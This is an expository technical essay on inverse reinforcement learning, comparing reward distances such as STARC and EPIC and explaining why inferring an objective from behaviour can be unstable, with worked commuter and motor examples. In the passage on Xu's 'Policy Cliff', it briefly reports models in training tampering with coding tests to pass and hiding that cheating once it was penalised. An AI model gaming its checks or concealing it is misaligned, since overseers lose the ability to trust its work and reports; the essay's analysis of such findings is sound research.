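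The theorems don't establish how far apart U and L are, so the distance may be only a rough guide to regret in a particular environment. The distance can also be hard to estimate. For large environments, Skalse and colleagues replace the first step with an adjustment that needs only simulated experience. They tested this on a simulated robot arm, using a scale from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve the result. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 instead of 0, and the exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71 instead of 2. The method still put the four reward functions they tested in the expected order, which is enough for comparing candidates but not for certifying that one is close to the true reward.

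### EPIC, an earlier distance

Gleave et al. (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already proposed a distance called EPIC, for "Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison". It also removes shaping and scale. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions across transitions, and converts it into a distance from 0 to 1:

√( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Skalse and Abate reject EPIC mainly because it does not remove redistribution. They show that redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two others whose EPIC distance from each other is as close to 1, the maximum, as one likes. Yet both rank all policies alike, and every standard behavioural model gives them the same behaviour. Even an observer with a perfect model of the agent and unlimited data could therefore be almost as wrong as possible, as measured by EPIC.

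Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's limit on regret is relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A loss that looks small relative to those numbers may be nearly everything the agent could have gained. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also points out that EPIC can be calculated exactly only in small environments, because the calculation needs the reward of every transition.

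Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Details that make no difference to the STARC theorems affected the correlations a good deal in practice. Measuring length differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one such change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052.

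EPIC's main fault is that it does not depend on how the environment works, but this also gives it an advantage. Gleave et al. prove that its limit on regret holds for optimal policies even in an environment that works differently. STARC puts the two bus passengers at distance zero until the service improves, whereas EPIC gives them a positive distance from the start. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can calculate STARC for the new environment, but this requires knowing the environment in which the objective will be used, or at least being able to simulate it.

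### The same error in two motors

The motor from the previous section shows how much the environment matters. Suppose its true ratio q/r is 98, which gives a gain of 0.99, but an observer measures the gain as 0.999 and so infers a ratio of 998. How much worse does a controller built on the inferred ratio perform than one built on the true ratio?

Set r = 1. A controller with gain k leaves a fraction 1 − k of the error after each step, so from a starting error of 1 its total cost is

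J(k) = (q + k²) · (1 + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)⁴ + …) = (q + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

Now put in the true weight on error, which is 98.01 before rounding:

- J(0.99) = 99.0000
- J(0.999) = 99.0081

Using the wrong objective instead of the right one raises the total cost by 0.008 per cent. Most of that total is the cost of the starting error, which no controller can avoid. Excluding that, the increase is still only 0.8 per cent.

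Now make the action a hundred times weaker:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01u(t)

Let v = 0.01u be the distance that the platform actually moves. Then u² = 10,000v², so this is the original problem with a weight of 10,000 on v² instead of 1. The fraction g of the error that the best controller removes at each step now satisfies

g² / (1 − g) = q / 10,000

With q = 98 this gives g = 0.094, and with q = 998 it gives g = 0.270. The total cost by the true objective is

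J(g) = (98 + 10,000g²) / (1 − (1 − g)²)

which comes to 1,040 for the right controller and 1,770 for the wrong one, an increase of 70 per cent. A controller that believes the ratio is 998 spends far too much effort on removing the error quickly. In the original system the extra effort was negligible, because a ratio of 98 already justified removing nearly all of the error in one step.

A distance calculated from the weights alone would be the same for both motors, so it could not predict both results. STARC can differ between environments because its first step depends on how the environment works. Its theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover this example. The worst controllers for the motor have unlimited cost, so the losses here are shares of the best achievable cost rather than of the range from best to worst.

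An observer who had watched the weak motor would be very unlikely to confuse the two objectives, because that motor removes error almost three times as fast under one as under the other. The serious mistake is to infer the objective from the strong motor, where the difference is barely visible, and then use it to control the weak one.

### Is the instability an artefact?

A critic could say that the choice of distance creates the instability. If the commuters have rewards 0.01R and −0.01R and follow Boltzmann choice with β = 1, one takes the river road on 50.25 per cent of mornings and the other on 49.75 per cent. Their behaviour is nearly the same, and so are their objectives when measured by plain distance. The objectives are as far apart as possible only after STARC scales both reward functions up to a standard length. A theorem that no continuous behavioural model allows a stable inference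 relies on this effect, and Skalse and Abate themselves attribute it to a mismatch between plain distance and STARC distance.

A distance between objectives should reflect how the inferred objective will be used. Suppose an assistant will use it to pick the commuter's route. The assistant chooses the option with the highest reward, however small the margin, so it sends her along the river every day under 0.01R and through town every day under −0.01R. The two objectives are opposites for this purpose, and a small distance between them would hide a serious error.

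The critic is right if the aim is to predict the same commuter's choices on the same roads. For that purpose, 0.01R and −0.01R are almost equally good answers. Treating R and 100R as identical, as STARC does, would also be a mistake, because a Boltzmann commuter with the larger rewards chooses much more consistently. Plain distance, measured after removing shaping and redistribution, suits this task better.

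The size of the stakes can also matter. If the true objective is 0.01R, the worst possible mistake lowers the commuter's reward by 0.01 per morning, but STARC counts it as a total loss because that is all she could have gained. Skalse and colleagues defend this by arguing that the absolute figure depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward function. That is a good argument when rewards have no natural unit, but it is weaker when they are in money or minutes, since it is then meaningful to call a loss negligible.

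Even if the inferred objective is meant for an optimiser, STARC may be too strict, because it compares the rankings of all policies, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose one commuter's rewards for town, river and train are (0, 9, 10) and another's are (9, 0, 10). Both want to take the train, so an assistant that mistook one's rewards for the other's would do no harm. The STARC distance between their rewards is 0.82, which is larger than the distance between unrelated objectives, because the commuters disagree strongly about the two roads. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition of regret is "quite strong" and that a weaker one might allow a more permissive distance.

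The ranking of inferior options matters when the best one is unavailable. If the trains are on strike, the assistant that confused these commuters will send the first through town, for a reward of 0 instead of 9. The ranking also matters when an optimiser stops before it finds the best policy. In the experiment with random environments, Skalse and colleagues measured regret only for optimal policies, so the correlation of 0.856 suggests that the stricter distance predicts this narrower kind of loss fairly well, although random reward functions may not resemble those of real agents.

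Comparing objectives only by which option is best would be too crude. Rewards of (0, 9.99, 10) and (0, 10, 9.99) for the same three options have different best options, but an agent that confuses them loses only 0.1 per cent of the reward range. A more permissive distance would have to measure how much an agent loses by following the best policy for the other objective instead of its own, in the environment where the policy will be used.

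## Agents assumed to be perfectly rational

A perfectly rational agent follows the first of the three behavioural models, perfect optimality. If the train is worth 10 to such a commuter, she avoids a road worth 9.99 as strictly as a road worth 0. An observer can therefore draw a firm conclusion from any action she takes, even once, but this also means that a very rare action can overturn the whole inference.

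### One trip in a hundred

Suppose the commuter chooses each morning between the river road, with reward r₁, and the town road, with reward r₂. Both rewards lie between −1 and 1, so every possible objective is a point in a square.

| Mornings on the river road | Objectives that fit | Part of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | r₁ ≥ r₂ | half |
| 99 per cent | r₁ = r₂ | the diagonal line |
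| 50 per cent | r₁ = r₂ | the diagonal line |
| 1 per cent | r₁ = r₂ | the diagonal line |
| 0 per cent | r₁ ≤ r₂ | the other half |

If she takes the river road on 99 percent of mornings instead of 100, that rules out every objective under which she prefers it. A further drop to 1 percent rules out nothing more. More precise measurement doesn't help, because one trip through town in a million mornings would rule out the same objectives as one in a hundred.

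With a limited record, the conclusion depends on luck. If she takes the town road on 1 per cent of mornings, a record of 50 mornings has a 60 per cent chance of containing no such trip. One observer may therefore conclude that she likes the river road at least as much as the town road, while another, who watches over a different period and sees her take the town road, concludes that she likes the two equally.

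Equal rewards fit every row of the table, so an observer could avoid the jump by always reporting that the agent is indifferent, but would then learn nothing about her preferences. Ng and Russell's rule picks the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. It gives (1, −1) for the first row and equal rewards for the second, and the STARC distance between them is 0.5.

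With a third option, the error can be larger. Suppose the rewards for town, river and train are (9, 0, 10). The commuter takes the train on 99 mornings in a hundred and absent-mindedly drives along the river on the other. An observer who assumes she is perfectly rational must conclude that the river road is as good as the train and that the town road is no better than either. If the observer also concludes that she has some preference among the three, the inferred objective is 0.84 away from the true one. An assistant acting on this objective might send her along the river every day, for a reward of 0 instead of 10.

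### Regions and boundaries

With three options, the possible objectives fill a cube. The train is best in one third of the cube, the river road in another third and the town road in the rest. These regions meet along flat walls, where two options tie for best, and the walls meet in a line, where all three tie. If a commuter always takes the train, her objective can be anywhere in the train's region. If she sometimes takes the river road instead, her objective must be on the wall between those two regions, and if she uses all three options at different times, it must be on the line.

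The same picture holds for sequences of decisions. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for the feasible set, which they take from earlier work. In a problem with discounting, a reward function makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

V can take any value in each state. A(s, a) is a penalty that measures how far action a falls short of the best action in state s. It must be zero for every action the agent takes, and can be zero or any positive number for the others. The terms with V are only potential shaping, so the penalties contain everything the observer can learn about the agent's preferences.

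With 10 states and 4 actions, if an agent only ever takes one action in each state, 30 penalties and 10 values of V are free, so the feasible set has all 40 dimensions of the reward function. Each additional action she takes, however rarely, sets one penalty to zero and removes one dimension. If she sometimes takes every action in every state, only the 10 dimensions of shaping remain, which means she is indifferent between all actions. There are about a million (4¹⁰) ways to assign one action to each state, and each has its own region.

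If an agent's rewards were drawn at random from the cube, the chance of an exact tie would be zero, because the walls where ties occur have no volume. A perfectly rational agent would therefore almost never mix its actions, but people and animals mix theirs all the time. So when an observer sees a 99-to-1 split, it is much more plausible that the assumption of perfect rationality is wrong than that the two options are exactly equal.

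Restricting the kinds of reward can make the collapse worse. Suppose the observer assumes that the commuter cares only about travel time, at some fixed reward per minute. She always takes the quicker route at hundreds of junctions, but at one other she occasionally takes a 25-minute route instead of a 20-minute one. A perfectly rational commuter would do this only if the two routes were equally good, so the observer must conclude that the reward per minute is zero and that time is worth nothing to her at any junction. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove a general version of this result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If no flat boundary can separate the features of the actions the expert takes from those of the actions she avoids at any step of the task, the only reward function that fits is zero everywhere.

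### Why the set can suddenly shrink but not grow

A small enough change in behaviour can add an action to those an agent takes, but it cannot remove one. If the commuter takes the town road on 1 per cent of mornings, she will still take it sometimes after any change of less than one percentage point. If she never takes it, the slightest change may be enough for her to start. Each action she starts taking adds a condition that her objective must satisfy, and each action she stops taking removes one. So a small enough change can remove objectives from the feasible set but cannot add any.

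The feasible set is upper hemicontinuous but not lower hemicontinuous. Upper hemicontinuity means here that if a series of behaviours approaches a limit, and a series of objectives that fit them also approaches a limit, then the limiting objective fits the limiting behaviour. This holds because every condition has the form "this action is at least as good as that one", which remains true in the limit. Lower hemicontinuity would require that, for every objective that fits a behaviour, some nearby objective fits each sufficiently similar behaviour. The objective (1, −1) fits a commuter who always takes the river road, but for one who takes it on 99.9999 per cent of mornings, the closest objective that fits is (0, 0).

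The feasible set can seem to shrink or grow, depending on the direction in which the change is followed. As trips through town become rarer, the set remains a line, and it widens to half the square only when the trips stop completely.

This asymmetry matters when the data contain errors. Suppose the commuter is indifferent and sometimes takes the town road, but the record contains none of those trips. The observer's feasible set is then too large, but it still contains the true objective. If instead she strictly prefers the river road and a faulty sensor records one trip through town, the feasible set no longer contains the true objective. Recording an action that a perfectly rational agent never took can therefore make the observer's answer wrong, while missing an action the agent did take makes it less precise.

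The jump comes from treating the fit between an objective and a behaviour as all or nothing. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with a person whose rewards are 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for a bad vegetable soup, and who therefore always eats the muffin. Consider two guesses about her objective:

- 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup
- −1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup

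Neither guess is in the feasible set, although the first is nearly right and the second is nearly the opposite of the truth. Lazzati and colleagues propose measuring how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible under each guess, which here is 0.01 for the first and 2 for the second. Allowing a small shortfall is one way to make the inference more stable.

### When the objective changes instead

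A small change in the objective can also cause a large change in behaviour. If the town road is worth 1 and the value of the river road rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, a perfectly rational commuter switches from always taking the town road to always taking the river road.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this jump for sequences of decisions. If no reward changes by more than Δ, no action's value changes by more than Δ/(1 − γ). Small changes in reward also leave the best actions unchanged if every state has a unique best action, both under the original reward function and under all those close to it. So if γ = 0.9 and the best action in every state is worth 0.1 more than the next best, changing rewards by less than 0.005 cannot alter the policy.

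A tiny change in the rewards can abruptly change the policy when actions tie for best. Suppose a finite number of actions tie in some state, and some rule selects one of them. Xu's proof raises the value of one of the others by a tiny amount, then uses the equation for Q to find rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards are almost the same as the original ones, but the agent must now take the other action. Splitting ties equally doesn't avoid the problem, because two tied actions each have a probability of one half, and the slightest advantage for one raises its probability to 1.

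The agent loses almost nothing by such a switch, because the two actions are almost equally good under both the old and new objectives. Xu argues that this is not very reassuring for language models. In Go, the moves are only a means of winning, but people use the text a language model writes, so an abrupt change in its style or honesty matters even if the model's measured reward hardly changes.

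For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Ties should be common, since a text can be continued in many good ways, and a reward that depends only on the final answer gives every correct solution the same score. Xu uses such ties to explain several findings by other researchers, including one in which OpenAI models in training learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the models learned to hide it.

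These cases fit the theory only loosely. A model that tampers with tests when the grader cannot detect it is doing what earns more reward, so explaining its behaviour requires no discontinuity. The penalty on revealing reasoning did change the kind of cheating, but the theorems concern arbitrarily small changes in the reward, and Xu acknowledges that nobody knows how large this one was.

Xu also ran a more direct test, training a 72-billion-parameter model on three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly shifted the trained model's scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the training also penalised the model for departing from its starting point, and with such a penalty the best policy is unique and changes continuously with the reward.

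The change can still be very steep. Suppose a model initially gives two answers with equal probability, and the reward for one is 0.001 higher than for the other. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the value in Xu's experiment, the best policy gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If a small adjustment reverses the difference in reward, that share falls to 27 per cent. The experiment may therefore have found a steep but continuous change instead of a discontinuous one. Xu describes the work as mainly theoretical and says it lacks systematic empirical validation.

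### Forward jumps and inverse jumps

In a forward jump, nearly identical objectives produce very different behaviour. This is a problem for someone designing rewards, but it can help an observer by making a small difference between objectives easy to see. The observer's problem is the inverse jump, where a small change in behaviour implies a very different objective.

Under perfect rationality, both the forward jump and the inverse jump occur. Both are visible in a graph with the difference r₁ − r₂ on the horizontal axis and the share of mornings on the river road on the vertical axis. The graph is flat at 0 per cent for negative differences, vertical at zero, and flat at 100 per cent for positive differences. The forward jump occurs at the vertical line, where a small change in the difference can move the share from 0 to 100 per cent. The inverse jump occurs where the vertical line meets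 the flat lines. At the top, a share of 100 per cent fits every difference from zero upwards, but any share just below it fits only a difference of zero.

Other behavioural models can have one jump without the other. Suppose a driver puts a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on saving time. She drives at 50 + 10*w* kilometres per hour if *w* is at most 0.5, and at 60 + 10*w* if it is higher, perhaps because she then takes the motorway. Her speed jumps from 55 to 65 as *w* passes 0.5, but similar speeds always imply similar weights, so the inference is stable. The reverse is true of the noisy commuters with rewards 0.01R and −0.01R, whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward while the inference is unstable.

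Skalse and Abate make the same distinction when they define robustness to small changes in behaviour. They require objectives that are far apart to lead to behaviours that are far apart. This is a continuity condition on the inverse map, from behaviours to objectives, and it doesn't require similar objectives to lead to similar behaviours.

### A theorem that appears to rule out the jump

Metelli and colleagues prove that the feasible set is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the inputs. This result is consistent with the example of the two roads, despite seeming to contradict it, because of how they measure a change in behaviour.

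They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between −1 and 1. They measure the distance between two reward functions as the largest difference between corresponding values. The distance between two feasible sets is then the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the nearest one in the other. For the half-square and the diagonal, the worst case is the objective (1, −1). Its nearest neighbour on the diagonal is (0, 0), so the distance between the sets is 1.

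The theorem states that

distance between feasible sets ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps *h*, of

(H − h + 1) · (u + v)

The number *v* is the total difference between the two sets of transition probabilities for that action, and *u* is 1 if one policy sometimes takes the action and the other never does, and 0 otherwise. So *u* jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an action's probability rises above zero. Metelli and colleagues say explicitly that it matters whether the expert takes an action, not how often. By this measure, a commuter who takes the river road on 100 per cent of mornings is at distance 1 from one who takes it on 99 per cent, while commuters who take it on 99 per cent and 1 per cent of mornings are at distance 0 from each other.

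For the two roads, H = 1 and the environment is the same in both cases, so ρ = 1 and the bound is 1, which is the true distance. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't make the inference stable in the ordinary sense, because the measure of behaviour now jumps instead.

The theorem gives no useful limit on the effect of a new action. Whenever *u* is 1 for any action, ρ is at least 1, so the bound is also at least 1. But two feasible sets can never be more than 1 apart, because both contain the zero reward function and no reward is further than 1 from zero.

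The theorem gives a useful bound when the error is in the observer's model of the environment. If the task has 10 steps and the total error in the transition probabilities is at most 0.001 for each action, ρ is at most 0.01. Every reward function in one feasible set is then within 0.02 of some reward function in the other.

Even this stability depends on allowing a wide range of reward functions. Suppose bus A offers a window seat 50.1 per cent of the time and bus B exactly 50 per cent, and a passenger always takes bus A. If her reward depends only on where she sits, she must like window seats at least as much as other seats. But an observer who estimates the chance on bus A as 49.9 per cent would conclude that she likes them no more than other seats. Metelli and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that when rewards may depend only on the state, two almost identical models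 of the environment can give feasible sets that are at least 1 apart. If rewards may also depend on the action, the observer can still infer a strong liking for window seats (1 for a window, −1 for any other seat) despite the wrong estimate, by adding a bonus of just 0.002 for taking bus A.

The jump reappears when the observer has to learn the expert's policy from samples. For this case, Metelli and colleagues assume that every action the expert takes has at least some known minimum probability. Without that minimum, no number of samples is enough, because the expert may still take an action that has not yet appeared. An observer needs about 300 mornings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action whose probability is 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if the probability is 0.1 per cent.

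### Why the optimality model tolerates no misspecification

Skalse and Abate prove a negative result about perfect optimality that has a different cause. They ask when an observer who assumes one behavioural model can safely infer the objective of an agent that follows another. For a given error level ε, they require the inferred objective to always be within a STARC distance of ε from the true one, whether the agent follows the other model or the assumed one. The observer's model must also be able to explain every behaviour the agent might show.

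They prove that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, there is some error level below which perfect optimality fails this test for every other model. This is because agents that rank policies differently can have the same best policy, so the observer may be wrong even when the agent is perfectly rational. For example, two commuters who always take the train can be almost 0.87 apart if one likes the river road nearly as much as the train and the other likes the town road nearly as much. With these three options, perfect optimality therefore fails at every error level below 0.87. This failure comes from a lack of uniqueness rather than a lack of continuity, so it would remain even if behaviour never changed.

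With one state and two actions, the best policy reveals the whole ranking, because an agent can only prefer one action, prefer the other or be indifferent. But any two of these rankings are at least 0.5 apart. A different behavioural model must assign at least one objective either the behaviour that belongs to another ranking or a behaviour that the perfect-optimality model assigns to no objective. So even in this simplest case, the assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification at error levels below 0.5.

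Skalse and Abate also assume that a perfectly rational agent divides its choices equally among the best actions. A commuter with two roads can then take the river road on only 100, 50 or 0 per cent of mornings. A small change in behaviour can no longer turn a preference into indifference, because the model allows no other rate close to 100 per cent. But under this assumption, no reward function can explain a commuter who takes the river road on 99 per cent of mornings.

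## Agents assumed to choose noisily

Noisy choice looks like a cure for the jump. Under Boltzmann choice, a commuter who prefers the river road still takes the town road now and then, so one trip through town no longer proves that she likes the two equally. With two roads, the observer can calculate the difference in reward from the share *p* of mornings on which she takes the river road:

r_river − r_town = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

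A share of 99 per cent gives a difference of 4.6/β, and a share of 99.9 per cent gives 6.9/β. Each varies smoothly with the other, but the inference is still unstable where the agent chooses almost evenly and where she almost never takes some action.

### Near-even choices

The formula gives a difference of +0.004/β if the commuter takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings, and −0.004/β if she takes it on 49.9 per cent. Like the earlier rewards of 0.01R and −0.01R, these values are close together but imply opposite preferences, so the STARC distance between the two inferred rewards is 1.

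Ordinary sampling error can easily produce a discrepancy of this size. After *n* mornings, the standard error of the observed share (the typical size of its chance error) is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) ≈ 0.5 / √n

The standard error of the observed share falls to 0.1 percentage points only after 250,000 mornings, or nearly 700 years. Even then, if the commuter's true share of river-road trips is 50.1 per cent, there is a 16 per cent chance that the record shows more trips through town. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 680,000 mornings. For a commuter who takes the river road 60 per cent of the time, it takes only about 65. When the difference in reward is small, halving it quadruples the number of choices the observer needs.

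Knowing β more accurately doesn't help, because a wrong β changes the size of the inferred difference but never its sign. Skalse and Abate note that both noisy models are robust to any error in the noise level when STARC measures the distance between objectives.

### Rare actions

Suppose the commuter can also take the train, and chooses the train, river road and town road with probabilities (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). Under Boltzmann choice, the two roads must be equally bad. If the probabilities are (0.998, 0.0019, 0.0001), the river road is better than the town road by log(19)/β, or about 2.9/β. The plain distance between the two behaviours is only 0.0013, but the STARC distance between the inferred objectives is 0.16. As the probability of the town road shrinks further towards zero, the STARC distance rises towards 0.5, because the town road becomes so bad that the train and the river road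 are almost equally good by comparison.

Inferred reward depends on the logarithm of an action's probability, so an error of *e* in a small probability *p* shifts the inferred reward by about e/(βp). The same error therefore causes a larger shift when the action is rarer. The table shows this for the two roads from earlier.

| Share of mornings on the river road | Inferred difference, in units of 1/β | Rise in the difference if the share is 0.05 points higher |
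|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0.002 |
| 90 per cent | 2.2 | 0.006 |
| 99 per cent | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 99.9 per cent | 6.9 | 0.7 |

If an action has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never appears in a record of 1,000 mornings. The observed share is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite reward fits. When both roads have a probability of 0.001, the observer needs about 200,000 mornings to estimate the difference between their rewards with a standard error of 0.1/β.

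The error matters during a train strike. An observer who inferred that the two roads were equally bad would expect the commuter to split her trips evenly, while one who inferred a difference of 2.9/β between them would expect her to take the river road 95 per cent of the time.

Rare trips are also the most likely to have a cause outside the model. If the commuter drives through town once in a thousand mornings to collect a parcel, the frequency of those trips reflects how often she has one to collect rather than how much she dislikes the town road.

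### Small errors in the model of choice

Skalse and Abate analyse sampling error and slightly wrong models of choice together, since both give the observer a policy that is close to the one the model predicts. Let *f* be the observer's behavioural model and *g* the rule that the agent really follows. Then *g* is a δ-perturbation of *f* if the two rules differ but, for every reward function R,

distance between f(R) and g(R) ≤ δ

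For example, suppose a flood closes the river road on one morning in 250 and the observer doesn't know about it. The commuter otherwise follows Boltzmann choice. The flood lowers the share of mornings she takes the river road by at most 0.4 percentage points, whatever her rewards are, so her rule is a δ-perturbation of Boltzmann choice with δ = 0.006.

If she would take the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings without floods, the observed share is 0.501 × 0.996, or 49.9 per cent. The observer wrongly concludes that she prefers the town road. A longer record reduces sampling error but not this error, because she really does take the river road on 49.9 per cent of mornings.

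A behavioural model is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the inferred objective is within distance ε of the true one, whichever δ-perturbation the agent follows. The definition excludes perturbations that produce policies the model cannot explain, since it is unclear what an observer would infer from those policies.

Checking every possible perturbation would be impractical, so Skalse and Abate look for a property of the model itself. They call a model ε/δ-separating if it sends distant objectives to distant policies:

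if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then the distance between f(R₁) and f(R₂) is greater than δ

They then prove that a model is ε-robust to δ-perturbation exactly when it is ε/δ-separating. This holds for any choice of distance between objectives and between policies.

Suppose first that the model is separating. The agent has the objective R₂ and follows the perturbed rule *g*. The observer finds an objective R₁ that explains the behaviour, so f(R₁) = g(R₂). Since g(R₂) is within δ of f(R₂), so is f(R₁). Objectives more than ε apart cannot have policies within δ of each other, so R₁ must be within ε of R₂.

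Now suppose that the model is not separating. Then there are two objectives more than ε apart whose policies are within δ of each other. Define *g* as the rule that swaps these two policies and otherwise agrees with *f*. An agent with the objective R₁ now behaves exactly as the observer expects of an agent with R₂. The swap changes no policy by more than δ, yet it misleads the observer by more than ε. (If the two policies are identical, no swap is needed, because the observer cannot tell the objectives apart even with a perfect model.)

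The swapped rule is contrived, because no real agent acts normally except when it has one of two particular objectives. But the flood example shows that an ordinary perturbation can cause the same mistake.

### Why smooth models fail

Neither noisy model is separating. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no continuous behavioural model is ε/δ-separating under the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward function's values cause only small changes in the policy. However small the allowed perturbation, some agent within that limit can lead the observer to infer an objective that reverses the true objective's ranking of all policies.

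To prove this, take any reward function R under which some policies are better than others, and multiply it by a small positive number *c*. The objectives cR and −cR rank all policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. As *c* shrinks, both approach the reward function that is zero everywhere, so a continuous model must give them policies within any δ of each other once *c* is small enough. The commuters at 50.1 and 49.9 per cent are such a pair, with policies 0.0028 apart.

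The proof works for any measure of distance between policies that goes to zero as the action probabilities converge. Skalse and Abate add that a similar result holds if STARC is replaced by any other distance between objectives that limits worst-case regret from above and below, with 1 replaced by the smallest distance between any two opposite objectives.

So the theorem is true because behaviour varies smoothly with preferences, even though that smoothness seemed to solve the problem. In a separating model, behaviour would have to jump as a preference changed direction. When there are two roads, a model in which the commuter always takes the better road and splits ties evenly has this property, but it cannot explain a commuter who divides her mornings unevenly between them.

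Skalse and Abate prove that it does not help to rule out tiny reward functions by requiring every candidate to have at least a certain length, or by giving all candidates the same length. Nearly all of that length can come from shaping, which does not affect the agent's choices.

With only one state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward. Consider two commuters who follow Boltzmann choice with β = 1:

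- one gets 10.002 from the river road and 9.998 from the town road
- the other gets 9.998 from the river road and 10.002 from the town road

Both reward functions have a length of 14.14, so a rule based on length cannot distinguish them, even though the commuters' preferences are opposite. One commuter takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings and the other on 49.9 per cent.

The general proof does the same thing in any environment. It starts from a reward function R with no component of shaping or redistribution, so that R is at right angles to every shaping term. It then adds the same shaping term S to both cR and −cR. By Pythagoras, the squared length of each sum is

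c²‖R‖² + ‖S‖²

which is the same for both signs. One can choose S to give any required length, while *c* remains as small as one likes. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, 370 of the 400 dimensions can add to the length without influencing behaviour.

The observer could exclude these pairs by imposing a minimum length after removing shaping and redistribution. But this would assume that the agent cares at least a certain amount about what it does, and the observer would need a reason to believe that.

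### Does the problem affect only nearly indifferent agents?

The proof uses pairs of agents who barely prefer one policy to another. Skalse and Abate concede that this is "not too concerning by itself", since few agents are likely to have rewards so close to zero and a learning algorithm is unlikely to propose such rewards. They respond with the theorem about length, which shows that a simple rule about size will not remove the problem. For example, a commuter who gets 10.002 and 9.998 from the two roads is just as close to indifferent as one who gets 0.002 and −0.002. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is common.

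How common it is depends on the length of the record. Suppose that β = 1 and that the difference in reward between the roads is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. Only one commuter in 500 has a difference within 0.004 of zero. But with a record of 100 mornings, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 0.2. One commuter in ten has a difference within 0.2 of zero.

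A preference that barely shows in behaviour can still be strong, because the formula gives the difference in reward in units of 1/β. Suppose a unit of reward is a minute saved and β is 0.001. A commuter who takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings then loses four minutes every time she drives through town. She chooses very unreliably, but she would still benefit from an assistant that knew which road she preferred.

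Small differences can also add up over many choices. With β = 1 and γ = 0.999, always taking the better road is worth 4 units more than always taking the worse one, even if the difference is only 0.004 per morning.

The objection also fails for agents with very strong preferences. The commuters in the earlier comparison have rewards of (0, 9, 10) and (9, 0, 10) for town, river and train, and their objectives are 0.82 apart. If both follow Boltzmann choice with β = 10, each takes the train on more than 99.99 per cent of mornings. The first takes the river road about once in 22,000 mornings, or once in 60 years, and the second takes the town road equally rarely. Their policies are less than 0.0001 apart, although neither commuter is close to indifferent.

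As preferences become stronger relative to the noise, Boltzmann choice approaches perfect optimality, and the observer again learns which option is best but little about the others. With three or more options, a minimum on the strength of preferences is therefore not enough to make the inference stable, and the observer would also need a maximum.

The objection does succeed if the theorem is read as a claim about the typical case. Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case, so a single pair of objectives is enough for a model to fail, even if the inference works well for nearly all others. They suggest a way to study the probable case instead. If the observer can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with at least 95 per cent probability, and the model is robust within that set, then the inferred objective is close to the true one with at least that probability.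 The set might contain only simple reward functions, for example, provided the learning algorithm also looks for simple ones.

### How sampling error carries over to the reward

Statisticians have recently proved guarantees for noisy-choice models that sound much more encouraging. These guarantees are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, mainly because the statisticians measure the error in the objective differently.

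*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* studies an observer who knows the discount rate and the weight α on entropy, and records N steps of an agent's behaviour. The observer first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty for needless complexity. The observer then multiplies the logarithm of each estimated probability by α to get a provisional reward, and adjusts the shaping to find the smallest reward function that explains the estimated policy.

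The bound on the squared error of this reward has, up to a constant, the form

α² · (log(1/m) + 2) · (misfit + C·τ/N)

Here *m* is the lowest probability that any candidate policy gives to any action, and the misfit measures how far the best candidate is from the agent's real policy. C grows with the variety of the candidates and, slowly, with N. The mixing time τ measures how many steps pass before the agent's state barely depends on where it started, and so how many steps amount to one independent observation. If the misfit is zero, the squared error falls roughly as 1/N, so cutting the error itself tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

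This bound depends on the rarest probability only through logarithms because it weights the error in each reward by how often the agent takes that action. It can therefore be small even when the observer is badly wrong about rare actions. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) and the observer estimates (0.998, 0.0019, 0.0001). The observer is wrong by 2.9/β about the difference in reward between the two roads, but the weighted root-mean-square error is only about 0.08/β. This weighting is reasonable for predicting the same commuter while the trains are running, but it gives little weight to the error about the roads, which matters during a strike.

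The near-even case is also compatible with the guarantee, because the bound limits the absolute size of the error, not its size relative to the agent's preferences. An error of 0.005 is small in absolute terms, but it is enough to reverse the preference of a commuter whose true difference is 0.004.

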